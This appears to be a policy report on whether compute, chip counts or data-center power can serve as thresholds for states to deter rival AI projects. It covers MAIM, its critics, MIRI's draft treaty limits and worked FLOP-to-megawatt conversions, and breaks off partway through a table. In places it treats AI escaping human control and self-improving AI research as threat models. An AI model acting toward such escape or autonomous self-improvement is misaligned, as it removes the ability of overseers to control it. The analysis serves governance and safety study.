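# Training compute and cluster size as triggers for deterrence between states over AI

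## What a compute trigger is and the quantities it uses

Training an advanced AI model takes many specialized chips, buildings to hold them and a great deal of electricity. Some strategists propose that states base deterrence on this hardware. A government would warn its rivals that it would respond to any AI project beyond a certain size, measured in arithmetic operations, chips or electric power. The response could range from a cyberattack to a strike on the building that holds the chips. The aim is to keep any state from building AI powerful enough to dominate other states or escape human control. The precedent is nuclear deterrence, in which each side holds back because it expects retaliation.

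The largest known AI data center by electric power is in New Carlisle, Indiana. Amazon owns it and the AI company Anthropic uses it. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks such sites through satellite images and permits, estimates that its computers can draw 1,037 megawatts, enough for a city like San Diego. Suppose a government watches a rival finish a site like this. It has had little warning, because the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. It knows roughly how large the site is but can't see what it is for, since the same halls can be used to train a new model, run experiments or serve paying customers. The government has to decide whether size alone justifies a threat.

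### Triggers, thresholds and their errors

A deterrence trigger is an observable event or quantity that one state has said or implied would bring a response against a rival's AI project. The threshold is the numerical value that sets the trigger off. In the case above, the trigger might be the power available to the computers at a single site, and the threshold one gigawatt. Some triggers have no threshold. For example, a government could threaten to respond if a rival handed its AI research over to AI systems. A trigger based on hardware always needs a threshold, and two governments that agree on the trigger can still disagree about the threshold by a factor of a thousand.

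Any trigger can cause a reaction to harmless activity (a false alarm) or fail to detect a dangerous project. Lowering the threshold makes missed projects less likely but false alarms more likely. Among the 96 sites that Epoch AI covers, only New Carlisle would meet a threshold of one gigawatt for the computers alone. Four sites would meet a threshold of 500 megawatts, all of them in the United States and all with ordinary commercial uses. Both thresholds would miss a dangerous project that needed only 400 megawatts. Better satellites would help a government measure the size of a site but would do little to help it judge what goes on inside.

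Domestic law already uses compute thresholds. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, recommends treating a threshold as a filter that prompts further scrutiny, such as reports and safety tests. A regulator who sets the threshold too low wastes some companies' time but can correct the mistake the next year, whereas a state that sabotages a rival's data center by mistake cannot correct it so easily. A threshold that is good enough for requiring reports may therefore be too crude to base a threat on, unless the state responds to a crossing by first demanding an explanation.

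The best-known scheme of deterrence by sabotage is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) set out in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Under MAIM, a state that bids for AI dominance should expect its rivals to disable the project, for instance by covertly degrading a training run or making its chips fail. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes much the same arrangement, which it calls "Threat of Sabotage", and suggests that it may arise by default if sabotage is easy enough, though critics dispute whether it would be stable. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that each side's readiness to act must be common knowledge for the threat to deter without causing needless escalation. A rival also has to know what would provoke sabotage, and one way to make that known is to publish a hardware threshold.

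### How a model uses chips over its life

Pretraining is the first and traditionally the largest stage of training. Developers choose a structure for the model and give it billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. The model then works through an enormous body of data, mostly text, predicting each next piece, or token. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Each token requires arithmetic with the parameters, so the number of operations grows with both the number of tokens and the number of parameters. As a rule of thumb, the usual kind of language model needs six operations per parameter per token. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would thus need about 6×10<sup>24</sup> operations. No single chip could finish that in a useful time, so developers link thousands of chips for weeks or months.

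Post-training changes a model that already exists. Much of it is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, a grading procedure scores the attempts, and the training program makes the successful behavior more likely. Chips have to generate all those attempts as well as update the parameters, and reinforcement learning now uses a large amount of compute. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* still treats post-training as using far less compute than pretraining, which was true of an earlier generation of models.

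There is no agreed way to add up these stages. Most estimates of "training compute" cover only the final pretraining run, leaving out test runs and all later stages. The European Union's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. Two people counting in good faith could therefore report different totals for the same model. This is an inconvenience in law and would be a much more serious problem in a dispute between rival states.

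Inference means running a finished model to produce answers or do work. One answer takes very little computing, but a popular model may serve hundreds of millions of people, so inference can use far more operations over the model's life than training did. Inference is also easy to divide, because separate copies of the model can run in separate buildings, whereas pretraining has traditionally needed many closely connected chips.

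A company can move the same chips between these uses. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives two invented examples of how a company might report its computing. In one, research to make models more capable takes 66% of the total. In the other, where the company has agreed to slow down, that research takes 20% and service to customers takes 51%. The company could move from the first allocation to the second without changing its buildings or its number of chips.

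### Work, speed, chips and power

A FLOP is a floating-point operation, one arithmetic step, and the total number of FLOP measures the size of a training run. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures how fast a chip or cluster works. FLOP are like the distance a car travels, and FLOP/s is like its speed. The two are often confused, partly because journalists write "FLOPs" for totals and engineers write "FLOPS" for speeds.

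An observer can learn something about a data center's speed by looking at it, but a threshold in FLOP also depends on how long the chips work on a single job, which can't be seen in a photograph. For example, Epoch AI estimates that Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has a peak speed of 3.93×10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. At that speed, 10<sup>27</sup> operations would take about a month. In practice they would take longer, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other. The share of peak speed that a real workload achieves is called utilization.

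Chip counts are hard to compare because chips differ widely in speed and the word "chip" is ambiguous. Nvidia's GB200 combines two B200 processors, and the company's GB200 NVL72 server holds 72 processors, or 36 GB200s. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that when industry sources speak of "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips," they usually mean 50,000 single processors. An analyst who took this to mean 50,000 GB200s would overstate the cluster's size by a factor of two.

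To compare clusters built from different chips, analysts use the H100-equivalent, the computing speed of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI takes a cluster's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, the low-precision format that it believes most leading training runs use, and divides by the peak speed of one H100:

H100-equivalents = peak operations per second ÷ (1.979×10<sup>15</sup>)

For Omaha this gives about 199,000, although Epoch AI believes the site runs entirely on Google's own chips. The measure covers only arithmetic speed and leaves out memory and the connections between chips, both of which affect how well a cluster can train a large model.

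IT power is the electric power available to a data center's computers, excluding cooling and other overhead. Epoch AI assumes that a facility's total power at peak is 1.2 times its IT power if a big cloud company runs it, and 1.4 times otherwise. A "gigawatt data center" might therefore have a gigawatt of IT power, or a gigawatt of total power, of which only 710 to 830 megawatts is for computers. A government that announced a one-gigawatt threshold would have to say which it meant. IT power and total power both describe capacity, and average consumption is typically 60% to 80% of capacity.

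These quantities do not rank sites in the same order, as Epoch AI's estimates for four large American data centers show:

| Site | Owner | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 946 MW | 1,112,000 |
| Stargate, Abilene | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Fairwater, Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |

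A threshold of one gigawatt of IT power includes New Carlisle but not Colossus 2. A threshold of one million H100-equivalents includes Colossus 2 and Abilene but not New Carlisle, whose chips do less arithmetic per watt. Computing speed also grows faster than power over time. Epoch AI expects the Omaha site to have about 4.5 times its present computing speed by the third quarter of 2028, with 1.7 times the power.

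Compute stock, the broadest of these quantities, is all the AI chips that a country or company holds, measured in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* put worldwide deliveries at roughly 15 million H100-equivalents by late 2025. The 13 large American sites that the hub tracked at the time held about 2.5 million. A government that watched only those sites would have missed most of the world's stock.

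### Why more compute has tended to mean more capable models

The number of operations a rival uses to train a model gives some indication of how well the model will perform. A larger model trained on more data makes fewer errors when predicting unseen text, and increasing either the size or the data takes more operations. Prediction error falls smoothly as training compute grows, as long as the developer keeps model size and data in proportion. Researchers call the curves that describe this relationship scaling laws. Developers acted on this pattern by training models with more compute. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites an estimate that the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024.

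A rival state worries about what a model can do, which is much more loosely related to training compute than prediction error is. The smaller versions of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, could hardly add or multiply, but at about 2×10<sup>22</sup> FLOP the results rose well above chance. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, under which an answer with one wrong digit earns nothing, and hold that the underlying skill improves gradually. They may be right, but a government would still have difficulty setting a threshold, because the smooth error curve did not show where the useful ability would appear.

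Scaling laws also assume that methods and data quality stay the same, but both have been improving quickly. A smaller run with better data and algorithms can produce a stronger model. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists this among the weaknesses of training compute as a measure. MIRI, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, still favors FLOP limits because a government can apply them before a dangerous model exists. It also concedes that nobody knows how many FLOP such a model would take. Training compute is a fairly good guide to how much a rival is spending, but a less reliable guide to how capable the resulting model will be.

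### Where states stand in December 2026

As of early December 2026, hardware thresholds between states are only proposals. No government has publicly declared one as a trigger against a rival, and no agreement between states limits training operations, chips or power.

The United States and China have agreed on other AI matters. In September 2026 they set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to closely matching statements quoted in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Two months later, at talks in Shenzhen, President Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while President Xi called for human control of the technology, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed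 to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That agreement covers the use of AI in war and doesn't limit how large a project either side may build. The incident channel could conceivably carry a warning about a data center, but neither government has announced that it will be used that way.

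Washington restricts which chips China may buy. Bessent named Nvidia's H200 as the most advanced chip available to Chinese buyers under license. These export controls slow a rival's purchases but include no threat against a data center the rival has already built.

The compute thresholds in government laws and regulations apply to developers. The first was in President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked. The European Union followed with its own in 2024. The United States is now debating thresholds again, this time over a proposed cutoff of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump, objects that this is about one hundredth of the roughly 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP used to train the leading models.

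MIRI's draft agreement between states would forbid training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and post-training above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, and would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. By Sacks's figure, training the leading models took about a thousand times the 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP limit. People could keep using models trained before the agreement took effect.

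## The argument for drawing the line at hardware

*Superintelligence Strategy* gives data centers a large role in deterrence but doesn't specify how many chips or megawatts would trigger sabotage. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. It treats large data centers mainly as targets. As Hendrycks and Khoja explain in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a leading AI project needs billions of dollars' worth of equipment, in buildings so big and hot that a state can't easily move them underground, out of reach of conventional weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* also favors putting data centers in remote places, where a strike would not kill civilians.

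The three authors want states to tell "destabilizing AI projects" apart from "acceptable use," so that nobody disables a data center that merely runs a consumer chatbot. Outsiders can't see what a site is for, so a hardware trigger uses its size as a proxy. Once a site passes the threshold, the rival government responds without first determining the site's purpose. Whether this is sensible depends on how closely a site's size corresponds to the danger it poses, and on what else a government could monitor instead.

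### Testing a hardware trigger

In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis draws on the general literature on deterrence to list seven conditions for a threat to work. He uses "red line" for what this report calls a trigger.

1. The rival cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. The state making the threat can monitor the line.
3. It can communicate the line clearly.
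4. It is credibly able to carry out the threat.
5. It is credibly willing to do so.
6. The threatened harm outweighs what the rival could gain.
7. The rival responds to costs and benefits.

Abecassis thinks the lack of a usable red line is the main weakness of MAIM. He considers one that Hendrycks had offered as an example, a fleet of thousands of AI systems doing AI research with no humans involved. By that stage the rival may be close to superintelligence, and a government that waits for it has almost no margin for error. Automation also arrives gradually, with each new model speeding up researchers a little more, so no single step seems to justify an attack. Abecassis compares this to "salami slicing," in which an aggressor advances in pieces too small to fight over.

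In late 2026, a state that wants to match the leading models by the usual methods needs a very large number of chips, so a threshold somewhat below the size of today's largest sites would catch a rival that copied the leaders. It would miss a rival that found a method needing fewer chips, trained its model on a stronger model's answers, or divided the work among smaller sites. Abecassis's strict condition is that the rival have no other way to reach its goal. A low enough hardware threshold can meet that condition for a time, but nobody can guarantee that it will keep doing so.

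A low threshold has a further problem, because a hardware threshold works as deterrence only when it lies above what the rival has already built. Four American sites already have more than 500 megawatts of IT power, so China could not use a 500-megawatt threshold to deter the United States from building them. It would have to demand that the United States shut them down. Strategists call this compellence and generally consider it harder than deterrence, because the other side has to give up something it already has, in full view of its own public. A threshold meant to deter the United States would now have to be very high.

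The best argument for drawing the line at hardware is that other states can monitor it. A government needs no one's permission to watch a data center's construction by satellite, and construction takes many months. It is much harder to tell from abroad whether AI systems have taken over a laboratory's research. Thresholds based on power or buildings are easier to monitor than thresholds in FLOP, because the number of operations in a training run leaves hardly any trace outside the site. A government can check a FLOP threshold only if its rival opens its records.

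Drawing the line at hardware also eases a circularity that Abecassis finds in MAIM. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis objects that a state can't credibly threaten to punish a violation it can't detect, and that under MAIM it would detect violations through the same inspections it hopes to win by the threat. With a hardware line, a state can tell from outside whether a rival has a site above a given size, so it can threaten consequences if that site doesn't admit inspectors. It still depends on the inspectors for everything that happens indoors.

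A hardware threshold is easy to communicate. Engineers in both countries would understand "one gigawatt of IT power at a single site" in much the same way, whereas the meaning of "fully automated AI research" is much easier to dispute. But a rival would also learn from a clear number how much it could safely build. A government that announced a one-gigawatt threshold would have to tolerate Colossus 2, which falls about 5% short and could do much the same work, or admit that the number was not its real trigger.

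### Moving the line earlier

Abecassis concludes that states should set their triggers well before the point proposed under MAIM. He suggests responding when a rival builds up its capacity to fabricate advanced chips, or when compute is concentrated in data centers on the scale that frontier AI requires, but he gives no figure for either. Both triggers would change the purpose of the policy. MAIM is meant to stop a dangerous project while other advanced AI development continues, whereas Abecassis wants to forestall advanced development altogether and accepts that the world would wait longer for some of its benefits.

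Abecassis's reasons concern sabotage as well as monitoring. He doubts that an attack on a training run would achieve much, because developers watch a model's performance closely during pretraining. If they notice damage, they can go back to a saved copy and lose only the work done since then. Attacks on hardware have limits too. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. Chips of different designs, run by different operators in several places, would be even harder to disable all at once. In the war games Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, and both kept advancing at a slower pace. He concedes that this is a small sample. But if sabotage late in a project only delays it, a government has reason to act at a stage where the delay would be longer.

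Hendrycks and Khoja are more hopeful about sabotage, but one of their points supports an earlier trigger. They argue that the supply chains for the best AI hardware are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. Such a block would delay a rival more than the loss of a week of training, which the rival could repeat on chips it already had.

But an earlier trigger also makes the threat harder to believe. Years may pass between the opening of a chip factory and the training of a dangerous model, and most of the chips will go to ordinary uses. A government that threatens war over the factory has to persuade its rival, its allies and its own voters that it would risk war over such a distant danger. An earlier trigger therefore makes monitoring easier partly at the expense of the fifth condition on the list, credible will. Abecassis himself asks why states have not already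 used threats or sabotage, beyond export controls, to stop AI progress. Data centers have grown much larger since he wrote, and still no government has announced such a trigger. Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, but it did so during its conflict with the United States, and no declared limit on AI hardware was involved.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect national security officials to come to accept the disruption of AI projects once they understand what superintelligence could do. They point out that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930. This political prediction may come true, but until it does, a threat against chip factories would have little credibility.

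*AI 2040*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, imagines a world in which governments have accepted the idea. Humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public and deliberately enters a regime of "mutually assured compute destruction," in which states hold each other's hardware at risk as part of a wider settlement. This is much easier to imagine than a single government announcing a limit by itself, because a state that has agreed to a rule has already conceded that breaking it is serious.

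### What hardware fails to show

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold accepts that states should watch hardware closely but thinks they would learn too little from it. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), he calls compute, chips and data centers the "big three" observables and argues that they are unreliable proxies for progress toward superintelligence. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips and prepare to sabotage what turned out to be a national cloud computing service. It might also miss a powerful new model design that required no unusual purchases.

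Arnold would add a second set of three: new algorithms, new model architectures and methods that learn more from less data. His main example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that surprised Washington and cost far less than its American counterparts. The example shows that spending on hardware can mislead, but it is less clear whether Arnold's additions would help a government that needs a trigger. An algorithm is a few pages of text or code, and a foreign state can learn of an unpublished one only through spying or a leak. Arnold recognizes that spies who find out how far a rival has got may also bring home the rival's methods, so each side would treat monitoring as theft and hide its work more carefully. Hardware remains the quantity a state can watch with the least provocation, even if it is not the most informative.

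Arnold also worries that a laboratory might make a breakthrough and use it before any foreign government understood what had happened. In the fast takeoff that the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in *Superintelligence* (2014), the change takes minutes, hours or days. The chips would already be in place, so no new construction would reveal the breakthrough. A government that takes this possibility seriously has to limit hardware beforehand, at a level where even an unexpected advance would not be fatal, and nobody knows what that level is. Arnold's objection is therefore a stronger argument against a high threshold than against hardware triggers in general.

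Arnold also expects development to spread across many laboratories and sites. He counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models, several with more than one site, and thinks both countries' intelligence services may be unable to follow so many. Hendrycks and his co-authors had suggested that AI-assisted verification could help once development needed less centralization or less compute. Arnold replies that a deterrent can't depend on tools nobody has built yet.

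Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, analysts at the research organization RAND, raised a related concern about MAIM. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the three fear that a state with poor intelligence about its rival's progress would attack too early. A published hardware threshold might restrain such a state, since it would have to wait until its rival crossed the threshold and others could check that it had, but it might also give the state a respectable excuse to attack.

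An absolute number may also measure the wrong thing. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis from a think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues that superintelligence has no discrete threshold and that China's fear of an American lead would depend on the gap between the two countries' capabilities. If Chinese systems stay nearly as good as American ones, China is unlikely to lose its standing as a great power. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two other critics of MAIM, note that the countries are probably only months apart. On this view, a gigawatt site in Indiana should worry Beijing much less if China has comparable sites of its own. A government could express its trigger as a ratio, such as twice its own compute stock, but each country would then need a good estimate of all the compute the other holds.

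### Whether deterrence needs a precise line

Some critics say that MAIM has no clear red lines. Hendrycks and Khoja first reply that it has one. They think states should deter what they call an intelligence recursion, which is AI research and development that runs fully autonomously, rather than research in which AI assists people. They believe a recursion is the most likely way for one state to leap ahead of the others, and also a likely way for everyone to lose control. If a rival had a huge fleet of AI systems engineering the next generation by themselves, they write, disruption would clearly be warranted. They also dispute that a recursion would be over too soon to stop, because they say most projections have it taking months to years to produce superintelligence.

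Hendrycks and Khoja's more important reply, in their view, is that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested the threshold by taking down the American power grid. Courts also apply imprecise standards such as "reasonable." Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a threat tied to the word "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most tasks) would be too vague to influence anyone. But they argue that states could begin with a rough understanding and refine it in continuing talks. If the talks failed, the rival would learn from a minor act of sabotage that it had gone too far.

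The comparison with the power grid is limited because everyone can tell when a government has blacked out a foreign city, but a government whose companies are automating their research may not know when they have crossed the line. The companies are open about this ambition. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that Tencent's chief AI scientist has described recursive self-improvement as "a very plain idea" and that another Chinese company, Zhipu, is aiming for a "fully self-training" model next. American laboratories have similar plans. If China and the United States both approach recursive self-improvement openly and in small steps, an ambiguous line leaves each guessing which step the other will treat as decisive.

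Iran is a more useful comparison. Hendrycks and Khoja liken MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program before it produced a weapon. Power reactors generally run on lightly enriched uranium, so enrichment far beyond that level is suspicious in itself. Chips have no equivalent threshold, because the same processor can run a chatbot or an automated laboratory, and doing more of either takes more processors. This is the best reason to base the trigger on activity instead, but it also makes such a trigger hard to monitor.

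A hardware threshold can also work alongside a trigger based on activity. Running thousands of automated AI researchers takes many chips, so a state with few chips can't do it. Hendrycks and Khoja also favor an escalation ladder, in which pressure rises by stages, and they allow that inspections could later support triggers with wider safety margins than a recursion. A hardware threshold could be a low rung on that ladder, and crossing it would lead to questions and a demand for access. The threatening state would need evidence of automated research, or a refusal to answer, before doing anything worse. Crossing the threshold would therefore not have to be proof that a project is dangerous. But the threatening state would lose the simplicity that made hardware attractive, because it would again have to find out what happens inside the project.

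### What American strategists would act on

The most detailed recent American discussion of stopping a Chinese AGI project is *Superpowers and AGI* (August 27, 2026) by Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Stokes assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and asks how it would affect competition between the United States and China. He recommends that Washington find "a technically sophisticated way to track inputs to AGI," along with key performance thresholds for frontier systems. He also wants officials to rehearse an American intervention against a Chinese AGI project in a scenario exercise, including when to intervene.

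The recommendations don't specify the inputs or give figures for them. Hardware would surely be among them, but Stokes does not propose that any amount of it should trigger a response, and he pairs it with measures of what the systems can do. He leaves the question of when to intervene to the exercise. He also warns that the emergence of AGI may be neither discrete nor observable, in which case the stages a government might use to time its decisions would be hard to tell apart.

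Press coverage concentrated on the means of attack. In *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, Wilkins (2026) quotes Stokes on how a state that has fallen behind might sabotage the leader's AGI systems through physical infiltration or cyberattack. Those passages again treat data centers as a target because of what the rival's AI can do. At an event after publication, Stokes said that agencies including the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such action. So as of September 2026, a leading advocate of planning for strikes thought agencies still had to work out what evidence would justify them.

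Stokes also finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but that the Chinese AI community does not organize its work around AGI as Silicon Valley does, and perhaps never will. A large new data center in China could therefore be meant for factories, public services or commercial AI rather than a bid for dominance. An American analyst who assumed that Chinese companies build for the same reasons as American ones would overestimate the threat.

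Not everyone at RAND thinks the United States needs a trigger. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), the latter also one of the RAND critics of MAIM, propose that the country make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, without trying to restrict the pace of progress. Their proposal challenges an assumption underlying the whole debate, that a country could not withstand a rival's lead even for a while. If that is true, even a poor indicator might look better than none. But a country that could withstand a rival's lead could wait for better evidence, and errors in measuring hardware would matter less.

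### What Washington and Beijing have said in 2026

President Trump and President Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. They discussed AI each time, and officials' public language grew steadily more serious but no more specific. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed in November to establish "minimum guardrails." Trump said they had discussed superintelligence with great interest but had not gone into a definition. The next day he spoke of "joint guardrails." China's record of the meeting is short and, as jacquesthibs notes, adds little detail.

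The vocabulary may even have become less useful for deterrence. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that, after the September summit, the White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Taken literally, a government's warning to its rival not to build "super intelligence" would then apply to the whole industry. A threshold in megawatts or chips would at least avoid that confusion.

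*Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports Trump's opposition in Shenzhen to global AI rules, which makes a negotiated limit on hardware unlikely for now. A state could still declare a deterrence trigger without the other's consent, but a president who objects to limits on American companies would find it awkward to announce one that applied only to Chinese companies.

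The Chinese statement closest to the MAIM argument appeared on November 16 in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory. The article warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The analyst Matt Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Some readers take it as the journal's own view and not a change of policy, and it does not call for slowing down. But the danger it describes is close to the one that Hendrycks and Khoja want states to deter. If the two governments ever agree on a trigger, their published concerns suggest it is more likely to be self-improving AI than a quantity of hardware.

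In practice, however, the United States already acts at the early stage that Abecassis recommends, by limiting the supply of chips, though it uses licenses rather than threats. Just before the Shenzhen meeting, it tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the new curbs to strain the détente.

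## Turning a FLOP limit into chips, days and megawatts

A government can set a limit on training in FLOP, but it can't count a rival's operations by satellite. It has to work out what sort of data center could exceed the limit, and how quickly, and then look for that. The conversion uses one formula:

FLOP = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilization × seconds

An outsider can often estimate the number of chips and their peak speed, but utilization and running time depend on the operator. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) considered measuring memory speed and the connections between chips, which affect utilization, but judged these too complex and variable to serve as a clear trigger. A limit on peak speed therefore does not account for improvements in utilization. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute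 for AI* describes an Nvidia system that raises utilization without changing peak speed by splitting the running of a model between two groups of chips, each set up for its own part of the job.

### Three worked examples

An H100 can perform about 2×10<sup>15</sup> operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic. At 50% utilization it completes 10<sup>15</sup> a second, or 8.64×10<sup>19</sup> a day.

Sixteen H100s complete about 1.4×10<sup>21</sup> operations a day, so they need roughly two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. This is one reason why *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft agreement (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), sets 16 H100-equivalents as the largest cluster that anyone may keep outside a monitored facility. Such a cluster could pass the reporting threshold of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in about a week, but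 reaching the banned level of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would take what MIRI calls an unprecedentedly long run. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory.

Ten thousand H100s complete 8.64×10<sup>23</sup> operations a day. In 120 days they reach about 10<sup>26</sup>.

To find the cluster that reaches 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in the same 120 days, divide 10<sup>27</sup> by the work one chip does in that time:

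10<sup>27</sup> ÷ (8.64×10<sup>19</sup> × 120) ≈ 96,000 chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw roughly 10 megawatts, or one kilowatt each. At that rate, the 16 chips draw 16 kilowatts, about as much as ten space heaters, and the 96,000 chips draw 96 megawatts.

Real sites use more or less than one kilowatt per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's estimates work out to about 0.8 kilowatts at Abilene and nearly 1.3 at New Carlisle. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 170 megawatts of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.1 kilowatts each, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. A 100-megawatt site might therefore hold from 48,000 to 124,000 H100-equivalents. Over 120 days at 50% utilization, that is between 5×10<sup>26</sup> and 1.3×10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. An observer who knew the site's exact power but not its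 chips could not tell whether it could pass 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in that time.

The conversion gives the right order of magnitude. At one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, one gigawatt supports about 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP in 120 days. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, an older forecast, gives the same figure for a one-gigawatt campus. For five gigawatts it gives 3×10<sup>29</sup> FLOP, about six times the formula's result under these assumptions, so reaching that total on five gigawatts would require more efficient chips, more time or both.

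### Why a cluster limit needs a time limit

A limit on a cluster's speed restricts the size of a training run only if there is also a limit on how long the run lasts. At 50% utilization, a cluster with a peak speed of 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s (about 5,000 H100-equivalents) completes 5×10<sup>25</sup> operations in 120 days, 1.6×10<sup>26</sup> in a year, and 10<sup>27</sup> in a little over six years.

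Companies have good reasons not to wait that long. Chips and methods improve in the meantime, and a competitor who starts later on better equipment may finish first. Runs have still been getting longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that the compute used in leading training runs grew 4.8-fold a year, while the compute that developers' clusters could supply in a one-year run grew only 3.2-fold a year, with longer runs accounting for the difference. Epoch AI treats one year as a soft upper limit on the length of a run, which is a reasonable assumption for a company in a race but a less safe one for a state under a treaty. If nobody may build a larger cluster, a government that wants a more powerful model has less to lose by training for longer.

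Scher and colleagues deal with this by setting the speed limit very low. With only sixteen chips, a cheat would need two years to reach the training limit, which gives inspectors and informers many chances to notice. A high speed limit doesn't give them that time. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s for a cluster and 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for a training run as examples of figures that regulatory proposals cite. A cluster just under 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s, at 50% utilization, would pass 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in less than two and a half days. A speed limit that high can help a government decide which sites to watch, but it can't keep a run below the training limit.

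A speed limit also requires a definition of a single cluster. President Biden's 2023 executive order required reports on data centers with a theoretical maximum of 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s and 100-gigabit-per-second networking, according to Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*. Scher and colleagues use a broader definition, which treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between their servers exceed 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together on a job. Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building would exceed their limit even if they were not connected. A developer might still try to divide a large run into pieces that each stay under the limit, and Al Ramiah and colleagues warn that inspectors may struggle to detect this.

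### The limits in four proposals

Four proposals for international agreements give figures: those by Al Ramiah and colleagues and by Scher and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Koopmanschap and Barten collected the limits from all four. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes licenses at the same levels as *A Narrow Path*.

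The table converts each limit to H100-equivalents and megawatts, assuming 8-bit precision and one kilowatt per H100-equivalent. For limits in FLOP, it gives the size of the cluster that would reach the limit in 120 days at 50% utilization. For limits in FLOP/s, it gives the size of the cluster whose peak speed equals the limit.

| Proposal | Limit | Effect of crossing it | H100-equivalents | Megawatts |
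|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | Approval and monitoring | 1 | 0.001 |
| Scher and colleagues | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Ban | 96 | 0.1 |
| Scher and colleagues | 16 H100-equivalents | Move to a monitored facility | 16 | 0.016 |
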